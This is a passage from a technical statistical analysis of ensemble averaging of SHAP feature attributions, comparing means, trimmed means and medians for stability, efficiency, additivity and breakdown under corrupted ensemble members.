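DASH also scored higher than plain reseeding on these data, 0.925 to 0.862, but its selection step contributed little to the difference. Choosing 30 models at random from those that passed the filter gave 0.919, so most of the advantage must come from the earlier stages, which vary the settings and restrict the features. On the Superconductor data, which describe materials by 81 properties, averaging the highest-scoring models beat DASH with a score of 0.976. On California Housing, which has only eight features and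 milder correlations, the gain over a single model was not statistically significant.

DASH took about 3.2 times as long as the usual tuning of a single model, and reseeding took about 5.4 times as long. Reseeding was slower because it computed SHAP values for all 30 of its models.

### Separating the data from the seed

To separate the two sources of instability, Caraker and colleagues computed importances for all 49 combinations of seven synthetic datasets and seven model seeds at ρ = 0.9. They then divided the total variation into a part due to the dataset, a part due to the seed and a remainder. The table gives the sums of squares.

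| Source of variation | One tuned model | DASH | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.588 | 0.405 | −31% |
| Model seed | 0.636 | 0.089 | −86% |
| Interaction and noise | 0.341 | 0.056 | −84% |

The seed's sum of squares fell by 86%. Caraker and colleagues describe this drop as 60%, but 60% is the fall in the seed's share of the total, from 40.6% to 16.2%.

Consistent with the variance formula, averaging removed most of the variation due to the seed but left most of the variation due to the dataset, which all the members share. The dataset accounts for 73.6% of the remaining variation under DASH, so adding members would bring little improvement. In a separate test, loosening the filter raised the average number of members from 4 to 16, but stability rose only from 0.976 to 0.977.

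### Weaker results with nonlinear data

The nonlinear tests added a squared term, an interaction and a sine wave to the process that generates the outcome. Averaging made little difference at low correlations. At ρ = 0.5, stability was 0.850 for one tuned model, 0.860 for reseeding and 0.857 for DASH. The benefit was clear only at high correlations, where DASH did better than reseeding.

DASH's stability also fell, from 0.933 with uncorrelated features to 0.884 at ρ = 0.95, whereas it hardly changed in the linear tests. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble learn different interactions, and that averaging over these adds noise. This explanation is incomplete, because independent differences in the learned interactions should average out as M grows, like any other independent differences. Each repetition used newly generated data, so error shared by all members of an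 ensemble could also account for the lower stability, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Does averaging bring attributions closer to the truth?

A steadier attribution is not necessarily a more accurate one. Suppose the process that generated the data gives a feature the attribution τ, while the members' long-run mean is μ. The expected squared error of the consensus is

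$$(\mu-\tau)^2+\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right),$$

where σ² is again the variance of one feature's attribution. Averaging shrinks only the part that depends on M. In an invented case with τ = 0.50, μ = 0.40, σ = 0.10 and independent members, the typical error falls from 0.141 for one model to 0.102 for 25. It can never fall below 0.10.

DASH's benchmark can't settle the question, because its accuracy score counts an equal split of credit within each correlated group as correct. DASH is designed to spread credit, so a high score is partly a result of how accuracy is defined, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge.

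They also ran a test without this advantage. Only one of two correlated features affected the outcome, so the other should have received no credit. At ρ = 0.9, the inert feature received 6.8% of the credit from a single tuned model, 7.4% from reseeding and 8.9% from DASH. DASH's figure rose to 17.3% at ρ = 0.95. A likely reason is that DASH limits each tree to at most half the features. With only two features, each tree gets just one, so many trees can use only the inert feature. Every method still ranked the two features correctly and had a stability of 1.

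Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) provide the most relevant independent evidence in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They reviewed 181 studies that used SHAP or LIME, a similar method, and found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the real relationships in the data. To test this practice, they simulated 81 datasets with known relationships and trained models from several families. For each dataset, they kept ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of the best. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

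Wang and colleagues scored explanations on direction and strength. To score direction, they changed a feature's value and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. To score strength, they compared the model's ranking of the features with the ranking from SHAP values computed on the true data-generating process. Averaging the ten models' attributions improved direction for SHAP, but they report no such gain for strength. They describe the improvements as modest, and some datasets still had badly wrong explanations. On this evidence, averaging brings the direction of attributions somewhat closer to the data-generating process, but doesn't make attributions a reliable guide to that process.

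*Beyond single-model XAI*, the study that averaged a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, tested a different property, robustness. Vascotto and colleagues made small changes to each case and measured how well the feature ranking held up. On all five datasets, the average was less robust than the best of the three models. On the wine data it scored 66.7%, barely above the random forest's 66.6% and well below the neural network's 93.0%. The σ²/M formula does not apply here, because the three models are not interchangeable draws from one training procedure. Averaging a steady model with two unsteady ones can give a less robust result than using the steady model alone.

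Averaging also discards the disagreement between models, which can be informative. Across the 81 simulated datasets, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between how well the ten models' SHAP rankings agreed with each other and how well they matched the true process. Agreement between the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with how well the rankings matched the true process.

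Averaging a feature's importance over many models can hide how much it differs between them. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), an ensemble trained on the Framingham heart data gave steady predictions, but systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one member and ranked at the bottom in some others. According to *RoSHAP* (2026), some studies therefore report how often each feature is selected, or the whole distribution of its ranks. A doctor reading those results would see that the importance of blood pressure varies between models.

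## What trimming and medians cost when no member is corrupted

A trimmed mean ignores the values of the most extreme attributions, and a median ignores the values of all but the middle one or two. When no member is corrupted, the ignored values contain useful information, so both rules usually need more members than the mean to give a consensus with the same variance. Statistical efficiency measures this loss as the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the other rule, for the same number of members. A rule with an efficiency of 0.8 needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many members as the mean.

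### The variance of a trimmed mean

Let α = g/M be the share of members that the rule discards at each end. Treating the remaining members as a smaller sample without extreme values gives too low a variance, because a discarded member still affects the result. If a member's attribution moves from the middle of the sample to the top, the rule discards it and keeps a value that it would otherwise have discarded. The member then has about the same effect as if its attribution were equal to the cut-off.

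Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, derives this effect from the influence function, which measures how much a small amount of extra data at the value x shifts an estimate. Between the cut-offs, the trimmed mean's influence function is (x − W)/(1 − 2α), where W is the Winsorised mean, the average after replacing each extreme value with the nearer cut-off. Beyond the cut-offs the influence stays constant. The large-sample variance is the average squared influence divided by M, so

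$$\operatorname{Var}(T_g)\approx\frac{\sigma_W^2}{M\,(1-2\alpha)^2},$$

where σ_W² is the Winsorised variance, the variance of the attributions after the same replacement.

For example, when 10% is trimmed from each end of a standard normal distribution, the cut-offs are ±1.2816. The 20% of values beyond them contribute 0.2 × 1.2816² = 0.328 to the Winsorised variance. The values between them contribute 0.8 − 2 × 1.2816 × 0.1755 = 0.350, where 0.1755 is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The total is 0.679, and dividing by 0.8² gives 1.060, so the efficiency is 1/1.060, or 0.943.

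The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of trimming, next to the efficiencies that Caraker and colleagues report. The last two columns show how many members each rule needs to match a mean of 25 members and a mean of 120 members, the number that the ensemble-size rule gives for the closest Breast Cancer pair.

| Rule | Efficiency | Printed efficiency | Extra members | To match 25 | To match 120 |
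|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 5% per end | 0.974 | 0.992 | 2.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% per end | 0.943 | 0.966 | 6.0% | 27 | 128 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% per end | 0.837 | 0.862 | 19.5% | 30 | 144 |
| Median | 0.637 | 0.637 | 57.1% | 40 | 189 |

The calculated figures match those in statistics texts. *Robustification and performance evaluation of empirical risk measures and other vector-valued estimators* (Brazauskas, Jones and Zitikis, 2007) uses the same variance formula. For normal data, it reports that the trimmed mean has 1.02 times the variance of the mean at 4% trimming, 1.03 at 6%, 1.06 at 10% and 1.14 at 20%. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* also gives 1.06 at 10%, and the lecture notes *Efficiency of Robust Estimators* give a relative efficiency of 0.637 for the median.

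The three printed figures for trimmed means are too high and do not follow from the accompanying formula, (1 − 2α)σ²/σ_α², where σ_α² is the variance of the values between the cut-offs. For normal data with 5% trimming, σ_α² is 0.623σ², so the formula gives an efficiency of 0.9/0.623 = 1.44. At 25% trimming it gives 3.5. Both results are impossible, because no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the mean when the data are normal, so efficiency cannot exceed 1. The formula is wrong because it treats the retained values as an independent sample.

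The correction has little practical effect for light trimming. Caraker and colleagues say that 5% trimming needs 0.8% more models. The correct figure is 2.6%, but either way 25 members become 26. They also say that discarding one value from each end of 25 leaves an effective ensemble of 23, but this 4% trimming raises the variance by about 2%, so the effective size is about 24.5.

How much trimming increases the variance depends on the share of members trimmed. Discarding one value from each end increases it by 2% with 25 members and by 0.4% with 100. Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025), in *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, prove a similar result for rules that start from a preliminary estimate and reduce the weight of values far from it. If the total weight removed stays fixed as the sample grows, then under mild conditions the large-sample variance is the same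 as the mean's. A defence against a fixed share of corrupted members doesn't get this benefit, because the number of values trimmed must grow in proportion to the number of members.

The choice of rule also matters less when members share error. Suppose each member's deviation is the sum of a common error and an independent one, with a correlation of 0.3 between members. The common error shifts every member equally, so it shifts the combined attribution by its full amount under all three rules. With 25 members, the variance is 0.328σ² for the mean and 0.344σ² for the median, so the median's efficiency is 0.95.

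These figures describe one feature at a time, whereas a ranking depends on the difference between two features. Suppose the attributions of two features are jointly normal, with equal variances and a correlation of c across members. In large ensembles, the variance of the difference between their medians exceeds that of the difference between their means by the factor

$$\frac{\pi-2\arcsin c}{2-2c}.$$

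This factor is 1.57 when c = 0 but 4.5 when c = 0.9. Attributions can rise and fall together if, for example, some members make more extreme predictions than others. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels this shared movement, but subtracting one median from the other leaves part of it. Taking the difference within each member first, and then the median of those differences, brings the factor back to 1.57.

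### When the mean is not the best estimator

Caraker and colleagues describe the mean as the unbiased estimator with the lowest variance, whatever the distribution of the attributions. Both of their arguments for this depend on an assumption that holds for normal data but not in general.

One argument uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator. With M independent members, the limit is 1/(M × I), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about the parameter. Caraker and colleagues set I to 1/σ², which gives a limit of σ²/M, the variance of the mean. This is correct for a normal distribution. For any other smooth distribution that keeps its shape as its mean shifts, I is greater than 1/σ², so the true limit is lower than the variance of the mean.

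The other argument uses the Rao–Blackwell theorem, which shows how to improve an estimator that depends on more than a sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information about the parameter. Caraker and colleagues treat the sum of the attributions as sufficient, which is correct for normal data with a known variance. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, the sufficient statistic is the whole sorted list of values. Trimmed means and medians depend only on that list, so the theorem does not show that they can be improved.

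The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal, is a counterexample. Its Fisher information is 2/σ², and in large samples the median reaches the resulting limit, which is half the variance of the mean. The table gives M times the large-sample variance of each estimator for several distributions in standard form. The figures for the mean and trimmed means come from Brazauskas and colleagues, and those for the median come from the standard formula 1/(4f²), where f is the density at the median.

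| Distribution | Mean | 10% trimmed | 20% trimmed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.57 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.65 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.73 |
| Laplace | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Cauchy | infinite | 4.77 | 2.87 | 2.47 |

Light trimming works better than the mean or the median when the tails are moderately heavy. For a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, for example, the 10% trimmed mean has a lower variance than either.

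A few unusually variable members can have a similar effect. Nagy considers a mixture in which most values come from a standard normal distribution and a share ε comes from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. The median becomes more efficient than the mean at about ε = 0.1, or at ε = 0.026 if the wider distribution has five times the standard deviation. The survey *Robust Estimation* puts the mean's efficiency at about 70% in the first mixture with ε = 0.1. For that mixture, the Winsorised formula gives the 10% trimmed mean a variance of 1.30/M, compared with 1.80/M for both the mean and the median. DASH ensembles could resemble such a mixture if some of their varied settings produce much less stable attributions than others.

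The mean is still optimal in two narrower senses. If each member must have a fixed weight, equal weights give the lowest variance. The mean also has the lowest variance among estimators that are unbiased for every distribution with a finite variance. This second result excludes trimmed means and medians because they are biased estimates of the mean when the data are skewed.

The Winsorised formula also puts a lower limit on the trimmed mean's efficiency. Replacing extreme values with the cut-offs can't increase the variance, so the efficiency is at least (1 − 2α)², which is 0.81 at 5% trimming and 0.64 at 10%. The median has no such limit. Bickel and Lehmann's *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location* compared three broad classes of estimator and found that only trimmed means and some related weighted averages of quantiles were both robust and guaranteed to be highly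 efficient for every distribution.

The figures for a normal distribution are probably a fair guide for most features, since the differences between attributions in the Breast Cancer test were mostly consistent with that distribution. Features that can replace one another are a likely exception.

### Two interchangeable features

Suppose salary and bonus are interchangeable and their attributions form two clusters, with the first-mover always at the value H and the other feature at the value L. In an ensemble of 25, salary is the first-mover in 13 members and bonus in 12. The middle salary value is then H and the middle bonus value is L, so their medians differ by the full gap, H − L, just as they would in a single model. The means differ by

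$$\frac{13H+12L}{25}-\frac{12H+13L}{25}=\frac{H-L}{25}.$$

The most even split of 25 members is 13 to 12, and chance decides which feature gets the 13. At that split, with the values implied by the measured ratio for stumps, 67 and 33, the medians differ by 34 points and the means by 1.36. A lender using medians would conclude that salary matters twice as much as bonus, but a second ensemble could easily show the opposite.

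Adding members would not solve this problem. With any odd number, one feature has the majority, so a feature's median is H half the time and L half the time. The median's standard deviation is half the gap, the same as for a single model, whereas the mean of 25 members has a standard deviation of a tenth of the gap. An even number of members allows a tie, but 26 members split 13 to 13 only about 15% of the time.

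Light trimming does much less damage. Discarding g values from each end leaves a difference of (H − L)/(25 − 2g), which is 1/21 of the gap when g = 2. But trimming loses more efficiency here than with normal data. The extreme values already equal H or L, so replacing them with the cut-offs changes nothing, and the efficiency falls to its minimum of (1 − 2α)². Trimming one value from each end of 25 has an efficiency of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for normal data, and needs 18% more members.

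These calculations assume that every member falls exactly on H or L. In a real ensemble, the size of the problem depends on how far apart the clusters are. If the clusters are equally large bell curves, the median's large-sample efficiency is 0.47 when their centres are two standard deviations apart and 0.06 when they are four standard deviations apart.

### Five interchangeable features

With a larger group of interchangeable features, the choice of rule can change the ranking even when the ensemble is balanced. Suppose each of five such features has an importance of 5.26 when it is the first-mover and 1 otherwise, which is the idealised ratio at ρ = 0.9. In a balanced ensemble of 25, each feature is the first-mover in five members. An unrelated sixth feature has an importance of 1.5 in every member.

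For each feature in the group, the mean is (20 × 1 + 5 × 5.26)/25 = 1.85. Trimming two values from each end leaves 18 low values and three high ones, which average 1.61. The median is 1. The mean ranks all five features above the unrelated one, but switching to the median moves the unrelated feature from sixth place to first. Trimming three values from each end is enough to have the same effect, because it lowers the consensus to 1.45. A larger ensemble would give the same results, since the mean and median of a skewed distribution differ.

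If each member's first-mover is instead drawn uniformly at random from the five features, the number of high values for one feature follows a binomial distribution with a mean of five. The table shows the calculated chance that this feature ranks above the unrelated one, and the resulting flip rate between two independent ensembles of 25.

| Rule | Value in a balanced ensemble | Chance of ranking above 1.5 | Flip rate |
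|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.85 | 90% | 18% |
| Trimmed mean, g = 2 | 1.61 | 58% | 49% |
| Median | 1.00 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The median has by far the lowest flip rate because it almost always ignores the high values. It correctly describes the typical member, in which this feature is less important than the unrelated one, but it does not reflect the feature's larger average contribution. A benchmark that measured only stability would rank the median first here. The trimmed mean is the least stable because its value lies close to 1.5.

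The ratio of 5.26 exaggerates the difference between the rules. At the measured ratio of 1.90 for trees of depth 6, the mean would be 1.18 and the median 1, so only unrelated features with an importance between 1 and 1.18 would change rank relative to the group.

Trimming also behaves irregularly when a cut-off falls in the gap between the clusters. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean* (Stigler, 1973) showed that the trimmed mean is asymptotically normal only if the population has a single value at each trimming percentile. When a percentile falls in a gap, any value in the gap fits its definition. This happens in the example when g = 5, since the high values make up the top 20%. In 62% of random ensembles, at most five values are high, so trimming discards them all and returns exactly 1. In the rest, it returns a larger value. Tests that assume a normal distribution can then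 be badly wrong.

One remedy Stigler discusses is the smoothly trimmed mean, which gradually reduces the weights towards the extremes. *Empirical likelihood for generalized smoothly trimmed mean* (2024) constructs confidence intervals for it. In its data examples, the paper chooses the amount of trimming that gives the smallest estimated variance. That is reasonable for uncorrupted data, but an adversary who controls some values could influence the choice.

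### Consensus values that no longer add up

SHAP values for a single case add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and averaging over members preserves this property. Trimming each feature separately does not, because it can discard different members for different features.

In an invented example, three members each predict a risk 9 points above average for the same applicant, but each attributes most of those 9 points to a different feature.

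| | Salary | Bonus | Overtime pay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The medians account for only 3 of the 9 points, although all three members have the same total. With only two features and a fixed total, the medians would sum to that total, because one feature's value is always the total minus the other's. For example, the salary and bonus medians of 67 and 33 sum to 100. In the group of five, each member's importances sum to 9.26 but the medians sum to 5, so the medians leave out 46% of the total.

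Multiplying every consensus value by the same factor can restore the correct total, but it leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the unrelated feature part of the credit that the members assigned to the group. The factor can also become very large when positive and negative values nearly cancel. Discarding the same members for every feature would preserve additivity, but it requires a way to judge how extreme a member is across all its features at once.

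Losing additivity matters most when explaining individual decisions, such as in a notice showing how many points each factor took off an applicant's score. It matters less for global rankings, because mean absolute SHAP values do not add up to a prediction even in a single model.

### Trimming before or after taking absolute values

The order of operations also matters for global importance. Suppose five members give an applicant's income the SHAP values −8, −6, 1, 2 and 3. An analyst can combine these values and then take the absolute value of the result, or take the absolute values first and then combine them.

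| Rule | Combine first | Absolute values first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, g = 1 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Median | 1 | 3 |

The order also determines which members the trimmed mean discards. It drops the members with values −8 and 3 if it trims signed values, but those with −8 and 1 if it trims absolute values.

Taking absolute values first can also introduce skew. If a feature's signed values for one case are normally distributed around zero, their absolute values have a mean of 0.80σ and a median of 0.67σ, so using the median lowers the feature's importance by about 15%. If the normal distribution is instead centred far enough from zero that all the values have the same sign, the mean and median agree. Medians of absolute values therefore favour features whose direction is the same in every member.

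An analyst must also decide whether to trim before or after averaging over cases. A trimmed version of the full DASH procedure, which works case by case, could discard different members for each applicant. A trimmed version of the simpler definition, which averages global importances, would discard a member's value for a feature across the whole dataset. If a lender trims case by case to explain individual refusals but trims global importances to rank features, the two sets of results may disagree.

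## How far corrupted members can move each kind of average

Trimmed means and medians usually need more members than the mean does, but they limit how far corrupted members can move the consensus. The table gives the calculated consensus for one feature in an ensemble of 25 members, k of which are corrupted. Each attribution is the feature's share of the member's total importance. Shares from uncorrupted members follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each corrupted member gives the feature a share of 1.0, the largest possible.

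| Corrupted members, k | Mean | Trimmed mean, g = 1 | Trimmed mean, g = 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.360 | 0.343 | 0.220 | 0.216 |
| 6 | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.273 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 0.456 | 0.447 | 0.379 | 0.231 |
| 12 | 0.584 | 0.586 | 0.589 | 0.283 |

These figures are averaged over random samples of honest values and assume the adversary chooses which members to corrupt without regard to what they would have reported. Five corrupted members nearly double the mean, and trimming one value from each end hardly helps. Trimming five from each end works well until a sixth member is corrupted. With twelve corrupted members, only the median is still close to the honest values.

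### The breakdown point

*The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines the finite-sample breakdown point as the smallest share of values that an adversary must replace to move an estimate without limit. One value is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point in an ensemble of M models is 1/M, which tends to zero as the ensemble grows. A trimmed mean that drops the g highest and g lowest values breaks when g + 1 values are corrupted, because trimming removes only g of them and the last one enters the average. The median breaks when (M + 1)/2 values, rounded down, are corrupted.

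| Rule | Tolerated, M = 25 | Breakdown point, M = 25 | Tolerated, M = 40 | Breakdown point, M = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1/25 = 4% | 0 | 1/40 = 2.5% |
| Trimmed mean, 5% per end | 1 | 2/25 = 8% | 2 | 3/40 = 7.5% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% per end | 5 | 6/25 = 24% | 8 | 9/40 = 22.5% |
| Median | 12 | 13/25 = 52% | 19 | 20/40 = 50% |

Caraker and colleagues list breakdown points of 0%, 5% and 50% for the mean, the 5% trimmed mean and the median. Those are the limits for very large ensembles, and they can mislead in small ones. For example, they recommend a median over 40 models and say that it tolerates up to 20 corrupted ones, but the correct number is 19. The median of 40 values is the average of the 20th and 21st in ascending order, so if 20 corrupted models give huge values, the 21st is corrupted. Using only the 20th value would not help, because an adversary could make the corrupted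 values hugely negative instead.

Rounding matters more for light trimming. Five per cent of 25 is 1.25, so a 5% trimmed mean of 25 members discards one value from each end and tolerates one corrupted member. With fewer than 20 members, 5% rounds down to zero and the trimmed mean becomes the plain mean. The full DASH procedure usually keeps about 12 models, so a 5% trimmed mean would give no protection unless the analyst rounded up.

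No translation equivariant rule has a higher breakdown point than the median. All three rules are translation equivariant, which means that adding the same amount to every value adds that amount to the result. Suppose an adversary adds t to 13 of 25 honest values. Subtracting t from all 25 values then gives a second altered sample, in which those 13 are back at their honest values and the other 12 are too low by t. Each altered sample differs from the honest one in at most 13 values, but their results differ by exactly t, so at least one result is t/2 or more away from the honest result. The adversary can make t as large as it likes, so 13 corrupted members are enough to break any translation equivariant rule.

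### Attributions with an upper limit

Davies and Gather's definition applies only when an estimate can move without limit, but shares lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one member's share changes it by at most 1, so k corrupted members change the mean by at most k/M. In the running example, each corrupted member raises its share from about 0.20 to 1.0, which adds 0.8/25 = 0.032 to the mean. The adversary has less room to lower the feature's importance. If five corrupted members lower their shares to 0, the mean falls only from 0.20 to 0.16.

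Normalising each member's attributions to shares takes little computation and protects the average against absurdly large values, because every member then has the same weight, however large its raw attributions are.

A limited shift can still change a ranking. Suppose a second feature has honest shares with a mean of 0.30 and the same standard deviation of 0.05. Each corrupted member assigns all its importance to the first feature, so its share for the second is 0. The calculated averages change places with three corrupted members under the mean or the trimmed mean with g = 1, six under the trimmed mean with g = 5, and eleven under the median. The median breaks down only at 13 corrupted members, so its breakdown point overstates how many it takes to change this ranking.

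### What trimming leaves behind

Suppose that k is greater than g and that all the corrupted values lie above the honest ones. Trimming removes the g highest values, which are all corrupted, and the g lowest, which are all honest. That leaves k − g corrupted values among the M − 2g that the rule averages, so their share is

$$s=\frac{k-g}{M-2g}.$$

With five corrupted members and g = 1, trimming lowers the corrupted share only from 5/25 = 20% to 4/23 = 17%, so the trimmed mean of 0.343 is close to the plain mean of 0.360. With six corrupted members and g = 5, the share falls from 24% to 1/15, or 7%. An adversary gains nothing by splitting its values between the two ends, because trimming then discards up to g of them at each end.

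Once k exceeds g, each further corrupted member has a weight of 1/(M − 2g) in the trimmed mean, compared with 1/M in the plain mean. With g = 5, a sixth corrupted member raises the trimmed mean by about 0.053 and the plain mean by 0.032. This trimmed mean starts lower but rises faster, and at k = 12 it is slightly above the plain mean. At that point trimming reduces the corrupted share only from 48% to 7/15 = 47%, and it also discards the five lowest honest values, which raises the honest average from 0.20 to 0.23. When k is more than half of M, trimming increases the corrupted share.

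The person combining the values has to choose g without knowing k. When the honest values are normally distributed, guessing too high adds little variance. With 25 members, trimming 20% from each end (g = 5) protects against up to five corrupted members and raises the variance by about 14% compared with the mean, which protects against none. Protecting against twelve requires g = 12, which gives the median and raises the variance by 57%.

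### False values inside the honest range

A trimmed mean discards values by rank, so a false value that looks ordinary can survive. Trimmed means are also studied in distributed learning, where a central server averages numbers sent by many machines, some of which may be faulty or hostile. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves that if k is at most g, every corrupted value that survives trimming lies between the smallest and largest honest values. This is because a corrupted value above all the honest ones is among the k highest values, and trimming removes at least that many from the top.

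*Phocas* (2018) gives a tighter result, which limits each surviving value by its rank among the honest ones. The lemma covers k < g, but the same counting works when k = g. With five corrupted members and g = 5, the trimmed mean must lie between the average of the 15 lowest and the average of the 15 highest of the 20 honest values. In the running example, that range is 0.180 to 0.220. If all five corrupted members report 1.0, the trimmed mean reaches the maximum of 0.220.

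The adversary can do almost as much damage without reporting anything unusual. Suppose the five corrupted members report 0.25, one standard deviation above the honest mean. About three of the 20 honest members would normally report a higher value.

| Five corrupted members report | Mean | Trimmed mean, g = 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.360 | 0.220 | 0.216 |
| 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

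The median is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how many values lie above it. The trimmed mean is only slightly lower. The modest false values move both robust rules further than they move the plain mean.

Raising one value never lowers a mean, a trimmed mean or a median, so an extreme report does at least as much damage as a moderate one, though a moderate one is harder to notice. Moderate values can do more damage than extreme ones under rules that discard values according to their distance from the centre. These rules also need a measure of spread, commonly the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 values, five of them equal to 1.3, in which changing one more value to 1.3 reduces this measure to zero. Every value other than 1.3 would then look infinitely far from the centre. The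 same could happen when many members never use a feature and all give it an importance of exactly zero.

An adversary who sees the honest values first can also choose which members to corrupt. Oliveira and colleagues show that the trimmed mean is then at most the mean of the original values with k more trimmed from the bottom and k fewer from the top. With k = g = 5, this bound is the average of the 15 highest of the original 25 values. The adversary reaches this bound by corrupting the five members with the lowest values and making them report high ones. In the running example, this raises the trimmed mean to 0.231, compared with 0.220 when the adversary chooses members without seeing their values.

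These shifts are small because the honest values cluster tightly around 0.20. The median can shift much more when features are interchangeable. In the earlier example, salary has 67 points of importance in 13 members and 33 points in the other 12, so its median is 67. If one of the 13 members instead reports 33, the same value as the 12 honest members, the median falls to 33, while the mean falls only from 50.7 to 49.3. A single corrupted member can therefore cut the median by about half, even though the median tolerates 12 corrupted members without breaking down.

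Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*, explain why no combining rule can avoid this kind of error entirely. Their adversary lowers the highest values in the sample to a fixed cap, and no procedure can distinguish the result from an honest sample from a distribution that never exceeds the cap. The same can happen in the balanced group of five interchangeable features, where each feature has an importance of 5.26 in five of the 25 members and 1 in the others. If an adversary controls those five members and reports 1 for the feature, all 25 values are 1. The true average was 1.85, but nobody can tell from the feature's 25 values that any were changed.

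### Why adding members does not help

Unlike independent random errors, corrupted values that all lie on one side do not cancel. If the share of corrupted models stays at 20% as the ensemble grows, the excess of values on that side also stays at 20%.

Suppose a share ε = k/M of the members is corrupted, and every corrupted value lies above the honest ones. Half of all members lie below the median, and all of these are honest, so they make up 0.5/(1 − ε) of the honest members. With ε = 0.2 this is 0.625, so in a large ensemble the median falls at the 62.5th percentile of the honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, this is 0.32 standard deviations above their centre.

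In the running example, the median therefore settles at about 0.216. With 25 members, five of them corrupted, its random error has a standard deviation of about 0.014, roughly as large as the bias of 0.016. With 2,500 members, 500 of them corrupted, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0014, but the bias is still 0.016. With the larger ensemble, a significance test on the difference between two features would be more likely to give a false order with high confidence, because the standard error shrinks while the bias remains.

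The next table gives the calculated bias for very large ensembles, in standard deviations of the honest values. The trimmed mean discards a fraction of the values from each end equal to the contamination share, which requires knowing that share.

| Contamination share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.34 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1.45 |

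The median has the smaller bias at every share of corrupted members, but this depends on the honest values being normal, or at least symmetric and concentrated around their centre. The salary example is far from meeting this condition because its values form two clusters.

*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations. In one contaminated setting, the median's bias barely changed as the sample grew (0.315, 0.317 and 0.318). The mean's bias rose from 0.573 to 0.780 because the simulated outliers were more extreme in larger samples.

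For normal data, the median gets worse only slowly as the contamination share approaches one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) studies normal values of which k out of n have arbitrary shifts. When k is between n/5 and n/2, the median's error is at most of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\log\frac{e\,n}{n-2k}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the unshifted values and e is about 2.718. For n = 25, the square root rises from 1.23 at k = 5 to 2.05 at k = 12. Guarantees that must hold for any distribution deteriorate much faster. Catão and colleagues bound the median's error, with high probability, by 2σ/(1/2 − ε) when the variance is finite. That is 6.7 standard deviations at 20% contamination and 100 at 48%.

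### Bounds that hold for every sample

Some error bounds make no assumption about how the honest values arose. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), a paper on distributed learning, proves one for the trimmed mean with g = k, and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses the same bound. The squared distance between the trimmed mean and the average of the honest members is at most κ times the variance of the honest values, where

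$$\kappa=\frac{6k}{M-2k}\left(1+\frac{k}{M-2k}\right).$$

When five of the 25 members are corrupted, κ is 2.67. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the error is at most 0.05 × √2.67, or 0.082.

The ranking argument from *Phocas* leads to a smaller constant. The trimmed mean can't exceed the average of the M − 2k highest honest values. For a given variance, this average is furthest above the honest mean when the k lowest honest values are all equal and the rest are also equal to one another. Working out that case gives

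$$|T_k-\bar x_{\text{honest}}|\le \sigma_{\text{honest}}\sqrt{\frac{k}{M-2k}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values in the sample. With five corrupted members the limit is 0.58 standard deviations, or 0.029, compared with the 0.020 calculated for normal values. With twelve corrupted members and g = 12, which is the median, the limit is 3.5 standard deviations, or 0.173. The median has not broken down at that point, but if the honest values are badly skewed it could be nearly twice what it should be.

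Honest members may also differ systematically, for instance because DASH trains them with different settings. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* allows for this. With k = g = 5 and M = 25, its bound on the distance from the common target is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}(D+V)+(D+U),$$

where D is the largest systematic offset of any honest member, V is the size of their average random error and U is the largest random error. If these are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.09, the bound is 0.15. It is loose, but it shows that systematic differences between members add to the possible error even when trimming removes every extreme value.

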